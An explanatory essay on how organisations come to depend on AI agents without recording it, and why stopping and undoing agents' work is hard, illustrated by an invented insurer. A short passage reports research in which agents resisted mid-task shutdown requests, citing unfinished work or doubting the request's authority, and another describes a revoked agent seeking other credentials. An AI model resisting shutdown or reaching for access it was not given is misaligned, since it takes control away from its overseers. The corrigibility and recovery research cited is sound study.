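# Undocumented dependence on AI agents and the difficulty of switching them off

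## What it means to depend on an AI agent and to switch it off

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools, accounts and data that an organisation gives it. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent might read an insurance claim, look up the policy, ask the customer for a missing photograph and then pay the claim. Over months of such work, other people and other software come to need what the agent produces, and often nobody writes this down. Dependence is undocumented when it appears in no register, contract, diagram or plan that the people deciding whether to stop the agent could consult. It does little harm until they have to stop the agent, perhaps because it has been making errors or because its supplier has found a security flaw. They can stop it easily, but they find out who needed it only when the complaints arrive.

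Agents are now common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Programming is one of the main uses, with 31 percent of the larger organisations scaling coding agents. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software product or feature because they could build it in-house. An organisation that does this has no vendor to call for help when the software breaks.

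How much agents may do without human review is less settled. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two polls by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56 percent of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they already let certain changes into production (the live systems that customers use) with automated tests but without human review, or were working towards that within a year. In July the figure had been 75 percent. Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, so part of the fall may reflect differences in who answered.

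### The switch, the agent and the people around it

People who ask whether they could switch an agent off may be asking about the machinery, about the agent's behaviour, or about themselves.

The off switch is the technical means of halting an agent or model, such as stopping its process or revoking its credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to reach other systems). An administrator can do this routinely for an agent that runs on known servers under the company's own accounts. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which analyzes how AI might contribute to human extinction, describes disconnecting a model as a practical and effective safeguard in many settings.

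Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to work against it. It matters when the agent receives the order to stop as an instruction, and also when the agent has enough access to get round a switch that someone else operates. Researchers can test for it directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request partway through a recorded run of an agent at work and records what the agent does next. The method includes six scenarios modelled on interruptions in real deployments and a way for the agent to verify the request. When agents did not comply, the reasons in their output included the priority of the unfinished task and doubts about whether the request had any authority.

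Doubt of that kind is sometimes justified. The same researchers also ran tests with shutdown requests planted in the task data, and an agent that obeyed every such request could be stopped by anyone able to add a sentence to a document. An organisation therefore needs an agent that stops for an authorised operator but not for everyone. Theorists have also asked whether very capable agents would have this disposition at all. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the pessimistic results of this theoretical work need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they support fears of catastrophe.

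Practical shutdownability is the degree to which an organisation that decides to stop an agent can do so within a time and at a cost it can bear. The switch-off cost is everything the organisation loses or spends because the agent stops, including interrupted work, replacement and retraining. The time to safe stop runs from the order to stop until every dependent is running acceptably without the agent, which may take a month even if the agent's process ends in a second.

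An organisation can have a switch that works and an agent that complies at once, and still be unable to afford the stop. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this position when they write that a body may keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system while it lacks any workable alternative. They gather the conditions for effective intervention into one expression, which in simplified notation reads:

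C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

C, the capacity to intervene, is a function of six variables. L is the ability to locate the process that needs stopping, O is how far people can observe its behaviour, A is whether anyone has effective authority to act, and I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts. D is how much important functions depend on the system, and B is the fallback capacity that does not rely on it. The function has no stated form and the variables have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with it, but it is a useful checklist. An off switch supplies only I. A company can have L, O, A and I and still have little capacity to intervene because D is high and B is close to zero. Neither better training of the agent nor a second switch would change this.

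They argue for it by reasoning and give no example of an organisation caught in this way. The evidence has to come from real stops, including the withdrawals of 2026. In a withdrawal, a model or agent is taken away from people who are already using it. A supplier or a government often makes that decision, so the users have to cope with a stop they did not choose.

### Using an agent and depending on it

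Depending on an AI agent means needing its output or actions to do one's own work, whereas using it only means drawing on its output. A dependent is any person, process or system with that need. Dependence can be tested by removing the agent and observing what slows down, what fails, and how soon.

How much an organization uses an agent is often a poor guide to how much it depends on it. Suppose a marketing team sends every text it writes through a translation agent. If the agent were switched off, the team would lose only an afternoon, because other tools are readily available. The finance department of the same firm runs an agent four times a year to prepare a regulatory return that nobody on the staff still knows how to prepare. Counting logins would wrongly rank the marketing team as the more dependent of the two. It would also leave out people who depend on an agent but never log in.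 A garage waiting for an insurer to pay for a repair depends on the agent that approves the payment, and the garage's owner may not know the agent exists.

Official statistics mostly measure whether businesses use AI, which doesn't distinguish a firm that would hardly notice losing it from one that would have to stop trading. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Bureau's October 2026 release and put the share at 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees, averaged over six surveys. That figure covers every kind of AI in any business function. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews from January to April.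 Its chapters cover adoption, impact, barriers, future plans and trust. One part covers how important the tools are to the businesses that have them, which is closer to measuring dependence, but no chapter is about how those businesses would manage without them.

Control Risks, a consultancy, says that most organisations can tell where AI is delivering value, but few can identify where they have become dependent on it. The firm gives no numbers for this and sells advice on the problem, so the claim deserves some caution, but nothing in the adoption figures contradicts it. It proposes checking whether an organisation can see, stop, reverse and substitute any AI system it uses. The off switch handles stopping. Reversing requires a rollback, which returns a system or its data to an earlier state after an agent has changed it. Substituting requires a fallback, meaning the people, procedures or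 other systems that can do the work while the agent is off. A company may be able to stop an agent but fail the other checks, and a demonstration of the off switch would not reveal this.

Dependence on an agent is documented if the people who decide whether to switch it off can look it up. It is not enough for somebody to know about it. An analyst who opens the agent's spreadsheet every morning knows that she needs it, but if she has told no one outside her team, her dependence is undocumented for the purposes of that decision. Undocumented dependence resembles technical debt in software engineering, the future maintenance work that a team takes on by building software quickly. Both save effort at first and create work later for people who may not have known to expect it.

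An organisation cannot observe the effects of an agent's absence while the agent is running. It can ask people to imagine losing the agent, but their answers will cover only the dependents they can think of. It can also run a planned outage, which deliberately interrupts the service, with or without notice, to find out who depends on it.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer shows how these quantities differ. Its AI agent handles 2,000 claims a day. The insurer keeps a register of everyone and everything that needs the agent's work, which lists 40 dependents. It employed 60 claims handlers before it adopted the agent and now employs 12, who can process 400 claims a day in total.

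That comes to about 33 claims per handler, and at the same rate the old staff of 60 would have processed 2,000. The insurer's staff could once have handled all the claims without the agent, but can now handle only a fifth of them. If the insurer switches the agent off and claims keep arriving at the usual pace, the backlog grows by 1,600 a day and reaches 8,000 after five working days. The 12 handlers would need 20 days to clear it, even if no new claims came in during that time.

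An administrator can still revoke the agent's credentials in a minute, and the agent stops when told to. The dependence is also documented, since the company's payroll shows exactly how many handlers have gone. A company can lose a lot by stopping an agent even when its dependence is fully on record, but a good record at least lets the directors work out that loss beforehand, weigh it against the harm the agent is doing, and hire or train accordingly.

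The register is the weaker point, because it lists 40 dependents and nobody at the insurer knows how many there are in total. Someone can warn the listed ones and arrange a substitute. Any others will find out when their own work fails, and the directors will hear from them only after ordering the switch-off. The directors can therefore estimate only part of the disruption, and they cannot tell whether the rest is larger. They might stop the agent too readily because 40 dependents looked manageable, or leave a faulty agent running because they fear what the list omits.

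### The argument from Butler to Joy

The worry that people might be unable to give up their machines is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar argued that machines were evolving and would eventually rule their makers. Because people depend on machines, the scholar proposes destroying only those the country can spare. He reckons that without any tools, or the knowledge to make new ones, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. The citizens then quarrel for years over a mangle, a laundry device that many washerwomen use, before they agree to abolish everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle. Butler was writing satire, but it is believable that people would accept the principle and then argue for years over one appliance they need.

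Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that many people dismissed the warning because they assumed that humans can always intervene in the machines they make. He replied that this ability is of little use to people who react too slowly. A driver may see a wall and still hit it before the brakes take hold. If a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

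Wiener is writing here about speed and missing information, not dependence. The factory owner did not need the bottles and could have halted the line any morning had he known. The insurer's directors may have the opposite problem, knowing that the agent has gone wrong but not what will happen once it is off. Wiener's more general point covers both cases. He argues that it is not enough for some human action to be able to change the machine's course, because people may have no basis for deciding to take it.

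Dependence is the central concern of a passage that became widely known through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before discovering that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought his reasoning needed to be answered.

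The passage supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. In this scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because those decisions bring better results. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running grow too complex for people to make intelligently. By then "turning them off would amount to suicide", and the machines are in effective control, though people never deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it.

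Much of this is open to dispute. Kaczynski describes a drift that nobody resists, but an organisation can pay to keep its staff in practice and can rehearse working without the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki, who make a similar argument without claiming that switching off would amount to suicide, say that the outcome is not inevitable and that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures would make switching off less disruptive. However, the argument would hold with a weaker premise. The insurer's agent does only one job, and even if it did that job no better than the 60 handlers did, a week without it would leave 8,000 people waiting for an answer.

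## How dependence on agents goes unrecorded

The insurer's register is incomplete because people can use the agent's output without telling whoever keeps the register. Software engineers knew about this problem before there were AI agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to explain why machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They traced much of the expense to undeclared connections between systems.

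### Undeclared consumers

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Predictions often go into a file or log that many people can open. An engineer with a deadline takes the most convenient data she can find, and nothing requires her to report that she uses it. Standard programming tools can trace which code calls other code, but few tools trace who reads a file.

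Suppose the insurer's agent gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, writes the score to a log, and holds back any claim above 80. Someone in the legal department has written a script that reads the log every night and sends the claims above 80, about 40 a day, to an outside investigator. The agent's owners then find that the scores run too high. They rescale them so that an old score of 80 becomes 60, and lower the agent's threshold to 60. All their tests pass. But the legal department's script still looks for scores above 80, so the investigator now receives five claims a day. The script gives no error, because a shorter list is still valid input. If the insurer switched the agent off, the script would find no new scores and send no claims, also without an error.

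The owners had made the scores more accurate but broken something they did not know about. Sculley and colleagues warn that undeclared consumers make any change to a model riskier and more expensive, even an improvement. They also describe the danger of hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world outside them. If the insurer retrains its fraud model every year on the cases the investigator confirms, fewer referrals will lead to fewer confirmed frauds. The next model may then score claims even lower, and the owners might mistake this for a fall in fraud.

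Entanglement makes it hard to switch off only part of a system. A model combines its inputs, so changing one changes how much the others matter. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the insurer's agent made mistakes only on water-damage claims, the directors might want to remove just its ability to handle those claims, but they would have to retest it on fire and theft claims before they could trust it. The paper draws on engineers' experience and illustrative cases. It does not count undeclared consumers or measure the problems they cause.

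### Hyrum's law and the left-pad removal

People also come to rely on behaviour that a system's makers never meant to offer. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever its makers promised. Google's handbook *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) illustrates this with hash tables, a way of storing data that returns items in no guaranteed order. Programmers nevertheless write code that works only with the order they happened to see. Some programming languages now shuffle the order to prevent this, and some code uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers.

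The insurer's agent pays approved claims within two hours, though no policy promises that. A garage that relies on this speed keeps little cash and buys parts on the day it finishes a repair. If human handlers took over and paid within three days, they would meet every written obligation, but the garage would still run short of cash for parts. A fallback can therefore do all the documented work and still fail people who depend on the agent. But the law is a rule of thumb about widely used systems, and an agent with three users may have no hidden dependence of this kind.

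Dependence can also be indirect. On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, who was in a dispute over a package name, removed 273 packages from npm, a public registry of shared JavaScript code. One of them, left-pad, only added characters to the start of a piece of text until it reached a set length. *kik, left-pad, and npm* (2016), an account by the company that ran the registry, reports hundreds of failures a minute from shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time, both in projects that used left-pad directly and in projects that depended on it through one or more other projects.

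Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a working copy as version 1.0.0. Many projects still failed because they depended on left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which requested version 0.0.3 specifically. The company restored the original from a backup by 4:55 pm and said the disruption lasted two and a half hours.

An organisation that stops an agent could seldom recover so quickly. JavaScript projects list the packages they need in a file, so npm could trace the failures to a specific version. It could also end the disruption by restoring left-pad, because its code wasn't faulty. An insurer that has stopped its agent for paying false claims can't solve its problem by turning the agent back on.

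At best, the insurer's register covers only direct dependents. If each of the 40 passes the agent's results to three unlisted others, the agent has 120 more dependents one step away. For example, the register might list the accounts department but omit the reinsurer that receives the department's weekly totals.

### Agents that staff build without approval

Employees have long used software that their IT department never approved, a practice specialists call shadow IT. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that agents will make it grow faster because they let people build small tools with almost no effort. Agents also leave behind scripts, automations and connections to other software that nobody approved. The paper cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61 percent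 had avoided revealing their use of AI. Those figures cover all AI tools, including chatbots.

At the insurer, one of the 12 remaining claims handlers might build an agent that reads the claims agent's overnight decisions and drafts letters to customers whose claims were refused. Five colleagues might then copy it. All six agents would depend on the claims agent, but none would be on the register. They would also be missing from the company's inventory of installed software, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer.

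Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show when such tools would multiply. They write X for the number of unapproved items in a given month and A for the number of employees using unapproved agents:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(this month) + ρ · A

Each user creates ρ new items a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of the existing ones. A fraction φ of the items are themselves agentic, and each of these creates σ further items a month without anyone asking. If σφ is less than δ, the total eventually levels off. If σφ is greater than δ, it grows exponentially, however few employees there are. With the paper's illustrative values (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.15 and σφ = 0.10), the total settles at ten items per employee, so a firm of 300 people would have 3,000. If the firm retired only 5 percent a month, the total would keep growing. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the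 model can't predict how many items a real company will have. It does show why finding the items matters, since an organisation can't deliberately retire items it has not found.

Agents are hard to find because they behave much like ordinary software. A program that installs updates, for example, also connects to a remote service and runs commands on the computer. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, alongside three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two detection rules based only on behaviour raised false alarms on every program that acted like an agent but connected to a non-AI service. Their own detector also checks which service a program contacts. It avoided those false alarms and found every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three.

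### Agents that call other agents

An agent can choose its tools while it works, and it may choose different ones for the same request on different days. A diagram drawn when the agent was installed may therefore omit another agent that the first consults only occasionally. Suppose an agent in the insurer's renewals department asks the claims agent about any customer with an unusual open claim, which happens in one renewal out of 50. Someone who compiled the register by watching a few renewals would probably have missed this dependence.

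*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 kinds of technical debt from earlier research on AI and describes what each would look like among agents. Undeclared consumers become agents that rely on each other's outputs or stored memory without any explicit specification, and hidden feedback loops become cycles in which agents react to one another and amplify an error. Only six of the 60 studies behind the list mentioned undeclared consumers, compared with 27 that mentioned problems with data, so researchers seem to have given the subject little attention. The team reasoned from definitions and did not inspect running agents to see how often such dependence occurs.

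*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) describes an insurance workflow, observed by one of its authors, in which separate agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. Each handover could fail, and a change to one agent could require rechecking the whole chain. The paper suggests redesigning the workflow so that the agents work in parallel. It gives no figures for the delay or the cost, but the case shows that agents can be hard to change even when their owners know the chain exists.

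### Models inside bought software

A company may also depend on a model that it never chose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. HubSpot, for example, automatically selects which OpenAI model its Breeze business agents use. Neither the vendor nor the business that deploys such an agent has a complete record of these dependencies, because the business can't inspect how the model behaves and the vendor can't foresee every use the business will make of the agent.

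The insurer might list its letter-writing software under the vendor's name and its claims agent under its own, without realising that both run on the same model. If the model became unavailable, the claims agent would stop, and so would the letter-writing software that the insurer had planned to use to apologise to customers.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells users or outsiders by default that it is an AI. This helps explain how a garage could depend on the insurer's agent without knowing it exists. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit, so a company has little information for working out who has been relying on them. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, and four did not. Some business platforms only let a company stop all the agents or withdraw the deployment, so stopping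 a faulty agent may also take away working agents that people depend on.

The Index has the advantage that its authors sell no monitoring software. However, they relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. An agent may therefore have a feature even if they found no document describing it. The Index also excludes agents that companies build for internal use, so it can't show how many of those go unlisted.

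### Shared accounts

An agent needs an account to open a database or send a payment. The quickest way to get it working is often to lend it an employee's password or an account that several programs already use. The log then shows the same account name whether the agent, the employee or another program used it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warn in *Back to the Future* (2026) that this makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. They add that a central register of agents is hard to keep when agents run on employees' own computers.

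The practice appears to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its report, *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), found that 43 percent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31 percent let agents operate under human identities, and 68 percent could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from those of humans. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

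Suppose the insurer's agent, an old payments program and a nightly report all use one account. The log shows that the account updates a table the accounts department needs every morning, but not which of the three makes the update, so nobody can tell from the log whether the department depends on the agent. Revoking the shared password would stop the agent quickly, but it would also stop the payments and the report.

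### Prompts fitted to one model

Developers adjust an agent's instructions until their current model behaves as they want. Hydari and colleagues describe teams adding instructions one by one, such as to be polite or not to promise refunds, until nobody can safely edit the whole set. If the supplier then updates the model, the same instructions may produce different behaviour. Sculley and colleagues found a similar problem in older systems, where the code that connected a ready-made package to everything around it tied the system to that package's quirks. They estimated that such code could make up 95 percent or more of a mature system.

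The insurer's payments program might release money when the agent's note begins with the word "Approved", because the current model always puts it there. If a new model or a replacement agent wrote "This claim is approved" instead, the note would be just as correct, but the payments would stop. No one listed the payments program as depending on the position of that word.

Programmers sometimes record such weaknesses in code comments, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. *PromptDebt* (2025), an analysis of 93,142 Python files, found that setting up prompts was the main source of admitted debt specific to language models. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), a study plan published before its results, reports that nobody had yet examined admitted debt in agent systems. It predicts problems with coordination between agents and with dependence on particular prompts.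 Searching comments can find only the shortcuts that a programmer noticed and wrote down, so it will tend to miss the dependence that would most surprise someone ordering an agent to be switched off.

### Agent output that becomes a record

When an insurer's claims agent enters "burst pipe" as the cause of a loss, the entry goes into the same database field that human handlers once filled in. A year later, the analysts who set premiums count those entries. They have never used the agent and can't tell which entries came from it, but their prices depend on its judgement. If the agent stopped, they would lose new entries but still rely on the old ones, including any that were wrong. Agents can inherit errors in the same way. Tukur and colleagues describe shared memory through which one agent's faulty information spreads to others.

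Estimates of how much company data comes from AI are weak. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports a survey of 750 business leaders by Osterman Research and AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. On average, respondents said that AI assistants generate 35.5 percent of enterprise data. Few executives could measure this, particularly where nobody labels AI-generated entries, so the figure is better read as an impression.

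### How many agents organisations fail to list

Surveys on this subject ask about unlisted agents but not about whether organisations record who depends on each agent. They are still relevant, because an organisation cannot have recorded who depends on an agent it does not know about. But even a complete list of agents, like the inventories some governments keep of their AI systems, may not show who relies on each one.

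The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of all respondents, 82 percent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41 percent had done so more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51 percent) and on language-model platforms (47 percent). Only 21 percent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions.

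The title claims more than the survey answers support. An agent that staff have discovered is no longer unknown, and organisations that search more carefully will discover more agents. The Cloud Security Alliance sees a contradiction in 68 percent of respondents being highly confident that they could see their agents, but some may have been confident because they had just searched. The survey also counts organisations that found at least one agent, so it does not measure how many agents remain undiscovered.

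An earlier survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), asked about records more directly. It questioned 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Only 21 percent of organisations kept a real-time register or inventory of their agents, and 28 percent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere they operated. The other 79 percent would include companies with less current records, such as a spreadsheet updated once a month. Strata Identity, another seller of identity software, paid for the survey and helped to write it.

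*Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a much lower figure from AvePoint's survey, in which 21.1 percent of organisations could not determine whether employees were using unapproved agents. For generative AI tools in general, the share was 17.6 percent, up from 6.3 percent a year earlier. These results are compatible with the 82 percent, because a company may have found an unknown agent in the past and now believe it would notice the next one. The leaders who answered AvePoint's survey may also know less about what runs on their systems than the security staff who answered the Alliance's.

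An estimate of the share of AI that goes unseen would be more useful than any of these figures. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor that studied its own customers and concluded that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in use at their organisations. If that held for agents, a company with ten on its list would have about 20 more. The share could be quite different elsewhere, because companies that buy discovery software probably already suspect that something is missing.

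## Stopping an agent mid-task and undoing its work

An order to stop a busy agent will usually arrive in the middle of a task. Suppose the insurer's directors learn that their claims agent has been paying false claims, and they tell an administrator to stop it at once. The agent is also partway through a genuine claim for a burst pipe in a customer's kitchen. It has approved the claim and told the bank to pay $2,400, but it has not yet emailed the customer or entered the payment in the ledger, the company's record of payments.

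Few claims will be at this point when the agent is stopped. If the agent works round the clock, handles 2,000 claims a day and takes 30 minutes over each, about 42 are in progress at any moment. If it records each payment in the ledger a minute after making it, only one or two claims will be paid but unrecorded. But if it saves its ledger entries for a batch at midnight, stopping it at 11 pm would leave almost a whole day's payments out of the ledger.

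### Four ways to stop the agent

The administrator can pause the agent's tasks, revoke its credentials, halt its process, or stop the underlying model from answering.

A pause is the most limited way to stop an agent. The agent starts no new steps but keeps its place in each task and its access to the company's systems. Work it has already passed on continues. The bank carries out queued payment orders, another agent keeps checking the photographs it was sent, and a scheduled program still runs at midnight. After a short pause, the agent can resume and record the $2,400 payment in the ledger. If the pause lasts overnight, the midnight program may find an approved claim with no recorded payment and send the money again.

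Revoking the credentials leaves the agent running, but the bank, the ledger and the email system refuse its requests. Some systems issue temporary passes that work until they expire, so the agent may keep some access for minutes or hours. Any agents it started may have their own credentials. The $2,400 has gone, and the agent can no longer record it in the ledger. It may keep retrying the entry, or try to reach the ledger with another credential it can find.

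Halting the process ends those retries but also erases the agent's working memory, unless the software saved a copy. That memory may hold the insurer's only record that the bank accepted the payment. Many companies run a supervising program that restarts any process that fails. Unless the administrator disables it, a new copy of the agent may start within seconds, find the claim approved but apparently unpaid, and pay it again.

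Stopping the model from answering has the widest effect, because no agent that relies on it can make another decision, not even copies and sub-agents that the administrator has not found. But it also interrupts every other agent on the same model, each with its own unfinished work. Ordinary programs keep running, so the payments program still releases money for claims that the agent approved earlier. Some software switches automatically to a second model if the usual one doesn't respond, and an agent built this way would continue.

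The administrator has to freeze the payment queue separately, because none of these steps empties it. The gentler steps preserve more information about unfinished work but give a faulty agent more opportunity to do further damage. An insurer that is losing money to false claims might reasonably halt the process and accept a messier clean-up.

### Finding out whether the money went

Whoever takes over the burst-pipe claim must find out whether the bank paid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a connection error does not prove that the remote action failed. Even if the agent had received an error message, the bank might have made the payment and only the reply might have been lost.

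Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how agents handle this situation. They built simulated business systems and ran each agent twice on the same task, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment the remote system completed the action, but its confirmation never reached the agent. The tasks included renewing a subscription and sending a wire transfer. To separate recovery from general competence, the researchers counted only the tasks that an agent could complete when nothing went wrong:

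recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without the fault)

Two small open models completed 84 percent of the tasks without a fault, but their recovery rate was only 47 percent. When the agents simply tried again, they carried out the action twice in 53 percent of trials. With simple retries, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21 percent of the time and duplicated the action in 66 percent of trials.

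Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Two commercial models using simple retries recovered in 78 percent of cases when the fault came before the action, but in 21 percent when it came after the action and before the confirmation. Simple retries never worked when the fault came partway through several linked changes. Checking the remote system before retrying raised the rate to 26 percent. An administrator who can wait for the agent to finish its current step will therefore probably have less to repair than one who halts it immediately.

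A well-known protection against duplicates is the idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. Sah and colleagues gave every simulated system this ability and computed each key from the task and the request, so that even a restarted agent would send the same one. The commercial models then recovered in 97 percent of cases and duplicated nothing. However, the insurer can't add this protection alone, because the bank's system has to check the keys. The main results come from only 12 tasks in simulated systems, and the interruption was a lost message. A deliberate stop may be harder to recover from, since the agent may not be there to attempt the recovery.

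### Saved states and sagas

Once the agent has stopped, the directors may want to undo some of its work. They could restore the ledger from last night's backup. This would remove the agent's entries, but it would also remove every correct entry employees had made since, and it would not bring any money back from customers' accounts.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information from its changes to the outside world. A company can always restore the information to an earlier state, but it can reverse only some of the changes. Restoring one without the other can cause new errors. If the insurer restored the agent's memory to last night's state and restarted it, the agent would have no record of paying the $2,400 and might pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, also describes restarted agents repeating earlier steps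 and taking irreversible actions twice.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a method that doesn't depend on restoring everything at once. They were concerned with long database transactions, which tied up resources and delayed shorter ones. A saga divides a long transaction into a sequence of smaller transactions, and other work can take place between them. The database system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed. If the steps are T1, T2 and so on, and the saga fails after step j, the system runs the matching compensating steps C in reverse order:

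T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The burst-pipe claim would make a saga of four steps.

| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the claim | Withdraw the approval | Another program may have acted on it |
| Pay $2,400 | Ask for the money back | The customer may have spent it |
| Enter the payment in the ledger | Add a reversing entry | Other departments may have used the total |
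| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on the first email |

The stop came after the payment and the claim is genuine, so the insurer should finish this saga by recording the payment and emailing the customer. If the claim were false, the insurer should reverse the saga by asking for the money back and then withdrawing the approval. The directors stopped the agent because they no longer trust it to tell genuine claims from false ones, so the 12 remaining handlers have to do that while also facing the day's new claims.

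Compensation also needs preparation, because a command that deletes a database, for example, does not contain the information needed to restore it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore requires each tool to save, before it acts, whatever a reversal would need. It treats some actions, such as external email and payments, as irreversible, and holds them back until the agents ahead of the one acting have committed their work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the company can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

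### Effects that neither method can reverse

The insurer can ask a garage to return a mistaken payment, but the garage may already have spent it on parts. A customer who reads that her claim has been approved may hire a builder that afternoon, and a correction the next morning won't cancel that contract. If the agent emails one customer's medical details to another, deleting the message won't make the recipient forget them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare how reversible each tool call is, and it addresses disclosure explicitly, partly for this reason.

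Changes to data are even harder to undo once other people have used the data, because the insurer may not know who those people are. It can correct a false entry in the ledger, but the reinsurer has already received a weekly total that includes it, and the analysts may have set premiums from the same figures. Undocumented dependence therefore makes an agent's work hard to undo, as well as making the agent hard to stop. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that if a company discovers a bad record, it can list the effects it has to compensate for. This would help with the agent's own payments and emails, but it would not reveal a script in the legal department that had been reading the agent's log.

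A company could instead prevent actions that it can't reverse. According to the summary in *Can You Undo It?*, *POLAR* (2026) does this by rejecting tool calls that fall below a threshold of reversibility. A claims agent would need a low threshold, since an agent that could never make a payment would be of little use to the insurer. Delaying payments might be more practical. If the payments program held each payment for an hour, the administrator could cancel the last hour's payments, but every honest customer would have to wait.

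### How well agents undo their own work

Research on undoing agents' work is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any rollback mechanism. Existing experiments suggest that agents rarely reverse their mistakes without being told to, and often fail when they try.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Starting from a point partway through a successful run, they made the agent go wrong, then gave it up to ten steps to restore the state from before the error. They counted the recovery as a success if the screen matched and replaying the rest of the original run still completed the task. The replay catches damage that a screenshot would miss, such as a changed settings file.

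The agents seldom restored an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1 percent of the time on average. Explicitly telling agents to return to a particular state improved recovery by about 18 percentage points on average across the models, but even the best agents often failed. Failed recovery attempts can also do harm. EvoCUA-32B completed 55 percent of its tasks without recovery attempts and 52 percent with them, though that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

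Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use a separate program to undo an agent's work. The program logs every tool the agent uses. If a step fails, it tries again, then looks for an alternative, and finally works back through the log to reverse the completed steps. This is attractive to the insurer, which would not have to rely on a faulty agent to repair its own errors.

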